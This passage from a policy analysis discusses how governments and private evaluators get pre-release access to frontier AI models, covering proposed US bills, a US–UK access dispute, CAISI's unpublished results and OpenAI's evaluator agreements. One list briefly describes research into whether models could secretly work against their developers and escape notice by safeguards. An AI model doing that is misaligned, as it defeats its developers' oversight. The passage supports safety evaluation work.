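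The auditors would mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. If the company had promised in its framework to test a helpful-only model, they could check whether it had done so. Otherwise they would have to argue that the framework was inadequate without such tests, and the words "sufficient access" wouldn't settle whether they were right.

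The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later split it into separate bills and introduced the part on the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if that work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would need evidence to use that power, and a test without safeguards would be an obvious source of evidence.

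According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would also have overridden state laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. This could have stopped a state from requiring tests before release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

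The second approach is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

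This bill comes closest to requiring developers to provide a version without safeguards, because its reviews are about capabilities. MeriTalk's account doesn't mention refusals or classifiers, but the bill directs the Commerce Department to write detailed regulations, and these could specify which version developers must provide. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If those are calendar days, the first period is about 21 working days, close to the minimum that Charnock and colleagues favour. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before launching, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

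Neither bill is close to becoming law, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report an appetite for AI legislation, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills.

| Source | Status | What it provides | Version without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK agreements | Voluntary | Access before and after release | Some companies supply one; no known duty |
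| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | "Access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days | Not specified in the quoted wording |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Requested for monitoring after release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with duties from January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports | No access to unreleased models |
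| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split up | "Sufficient access" for licensed auditors | Not specified in the quoted wording |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA access before release | Not mentioned in MeriTalk's account |

### The dispute over UK access

The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, Politico reported on 24 September 2026. According to ITPro, the models launched two days earlier were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

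Even if that was the policy, UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. US testers may have seen Astra first, or the policy may have been less settled than the official suggested.

All three September models were already on sale when Politico published its report, so UK AISI could have used them like any other customer. It couldn't have bought access before launch or a version with the classifiers off, because only the developer can supply those.

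A request for delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose a company gives outside testers four weeks before a launch and US agencies take the full 30 days the executive order allows. If the launch date doesn't move, UK AISI gets no time before release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. A Reuters report in The Straits Times said the companies and Trump's representatives hadn't immediately responded to questions. Neither the request nor its withdrawal appears to have involved a law or a published order.

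UK AISI has since tested at least one of the three models. Its 23 October study of attacks against outsiders included Opus 5.5 with the cyber classifiers off, so within about a month of the launch Anthropic had given the institute more access than an ordinary customer gets. The study also included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released earlier in September without giving it to UK AISI first.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna weren't among the eight models in that study or those named in December's reports on the Zero Energy cyber range. OpenAI did supply a pre-release version of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for those December tests, which suggests that it had resumed giving the British early access.

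### CAISI's leadership and unpublished results

The US government's wish to test models before release would be easier to defend if its own testing centre had stable leadership. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

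Control of the centre had meanwhile begun to move to the White House. Citing The Information, Reuters reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff. Cairncross, whose office later made the request about UK AISI, left his post in November.

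AP reports that critics of the change fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre could run more tests and still publish none of the results.

The halt in publication, which members of Congress began to question in August, is harder to defend. The centre still worked with UK AISI on the July test of Kimi K3 and published draft guidance on testing in November. But a company that wants to know how a leading American model performed, or a hospital deciding whether to prepare for new kinds of attack, can learn little from either.

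If a developer announces that CAISI tested its model before launch but no result is published, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI spent three weeks with a helpful-only version or three days with the public one. They also can't tell whether CAISI found a serious danger and, if so, whether it made the company fix the problem. The developer can quote whichever findings suit it.

The government has good reasons to keep some results secret. A list of the attacks that worked would help criminals, and classified tests are useful partly because companies can't train their models on them. But NIST could still publish which version it tested and when, which safeguards were off, and whether the developer made changes afterwards. AP compares AI testing with car safety testing, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

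UK AISI publishes far more of its results than CAISI does, so the public would probably have seen fewer early test results if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept withholding new models from UK AISI.

### Voluntary access and a legal duty

Supporters of voluntary access can point to 2025, when government testers worked closely with engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI. No statute required the companies to supply a model's monitoring logic or a range of partly protected versions, and it would have been hard to write one that described these in advance. A new safeguard can quickly make a law's wording incomplete, as Fable 5's arrangement for passing flagged requests to a weaker model shows.

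A company that trusts its testers may also tell them where to look. If the company is legally required to give access, its lawyers may decide what to hand over, and testers may get only what the law lists. If the law requires only "access", the company could comply by providing a version of the model that refuses every dangerous question.

One argument for a legal duty is that it would apply to the companies that have disclosed the least as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI. Under voluntary access, xAI could skip a survey about outside testing and Microsoft could describe its plans without naming a model. With a duty in place, a developer that cooperated wouldn't have to worry that a rival was saving several weeks by refusing. Testers could also publish an unwelcome finding without fearing that they would lose access to the next model. Even if it never led anyone to falsify a result, that fear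 could make an institute slower to criticise a company whose help it needs.

A legal duty would also remain in force if a company became less willing to cooperate or White House staff changed. The September dispute only partly supports this argument, because an American law requiring access for the NSA wouldn't have helped UK AISI and might have strengthened the case for letting US agencies test first. Britain could require tests before a company sells a model to British customers, but it would struggle to make an American company send weights or a helpful-only version abroad if the US government objected.

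On balance the case for a legal minimum is stronger, because companies could still give more access than the law required where there was enough trust. But the law would have to specify which version of the model they must provide, and the tester would need enough staff to use it. CAISI's $10 million a year wouldn't pay for many teams of specialists, and under Gottheimer's bill an agency that ran out of time could lose its chance to delay a launch.

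### Private evaluators as a partial substitute

OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to the independent assessments it had promised under a voluntary accord with the White House. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised the organisations "deep access" that can include early versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

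Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
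- Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models while they are still in training.

Neither government institute is known to have had access this deep to OpenAI's models. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings, and OpenAI expects reports from the wider programme. These evaluators may be able to tell the public more than CAISI currently does about how a model behaves during training.

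The four agreements are a weaker substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities. IT Pro's account of them doesn't mention helpful-only models or tests of how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Early versions of a model could include some without refusal training, but access to a model's internal workings doesn't guarantee that. SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that a private group can test dangerous capabilities well, at least in biology, when a developer gives it a helpful-only version.

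Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter most for questions about weapons, because a tester who isn't allowed to know the classified answer can't grade the model's. Private groups also have no more right to access than the institutes do. AP points out that companies can limit what these evaluators see and do without their evaluations. A licensing system like the one in the Great American AI Act draft would partly fix this by requiring large developers to retain an auditor, but a company that could choose among several might still prefer the least demanding.
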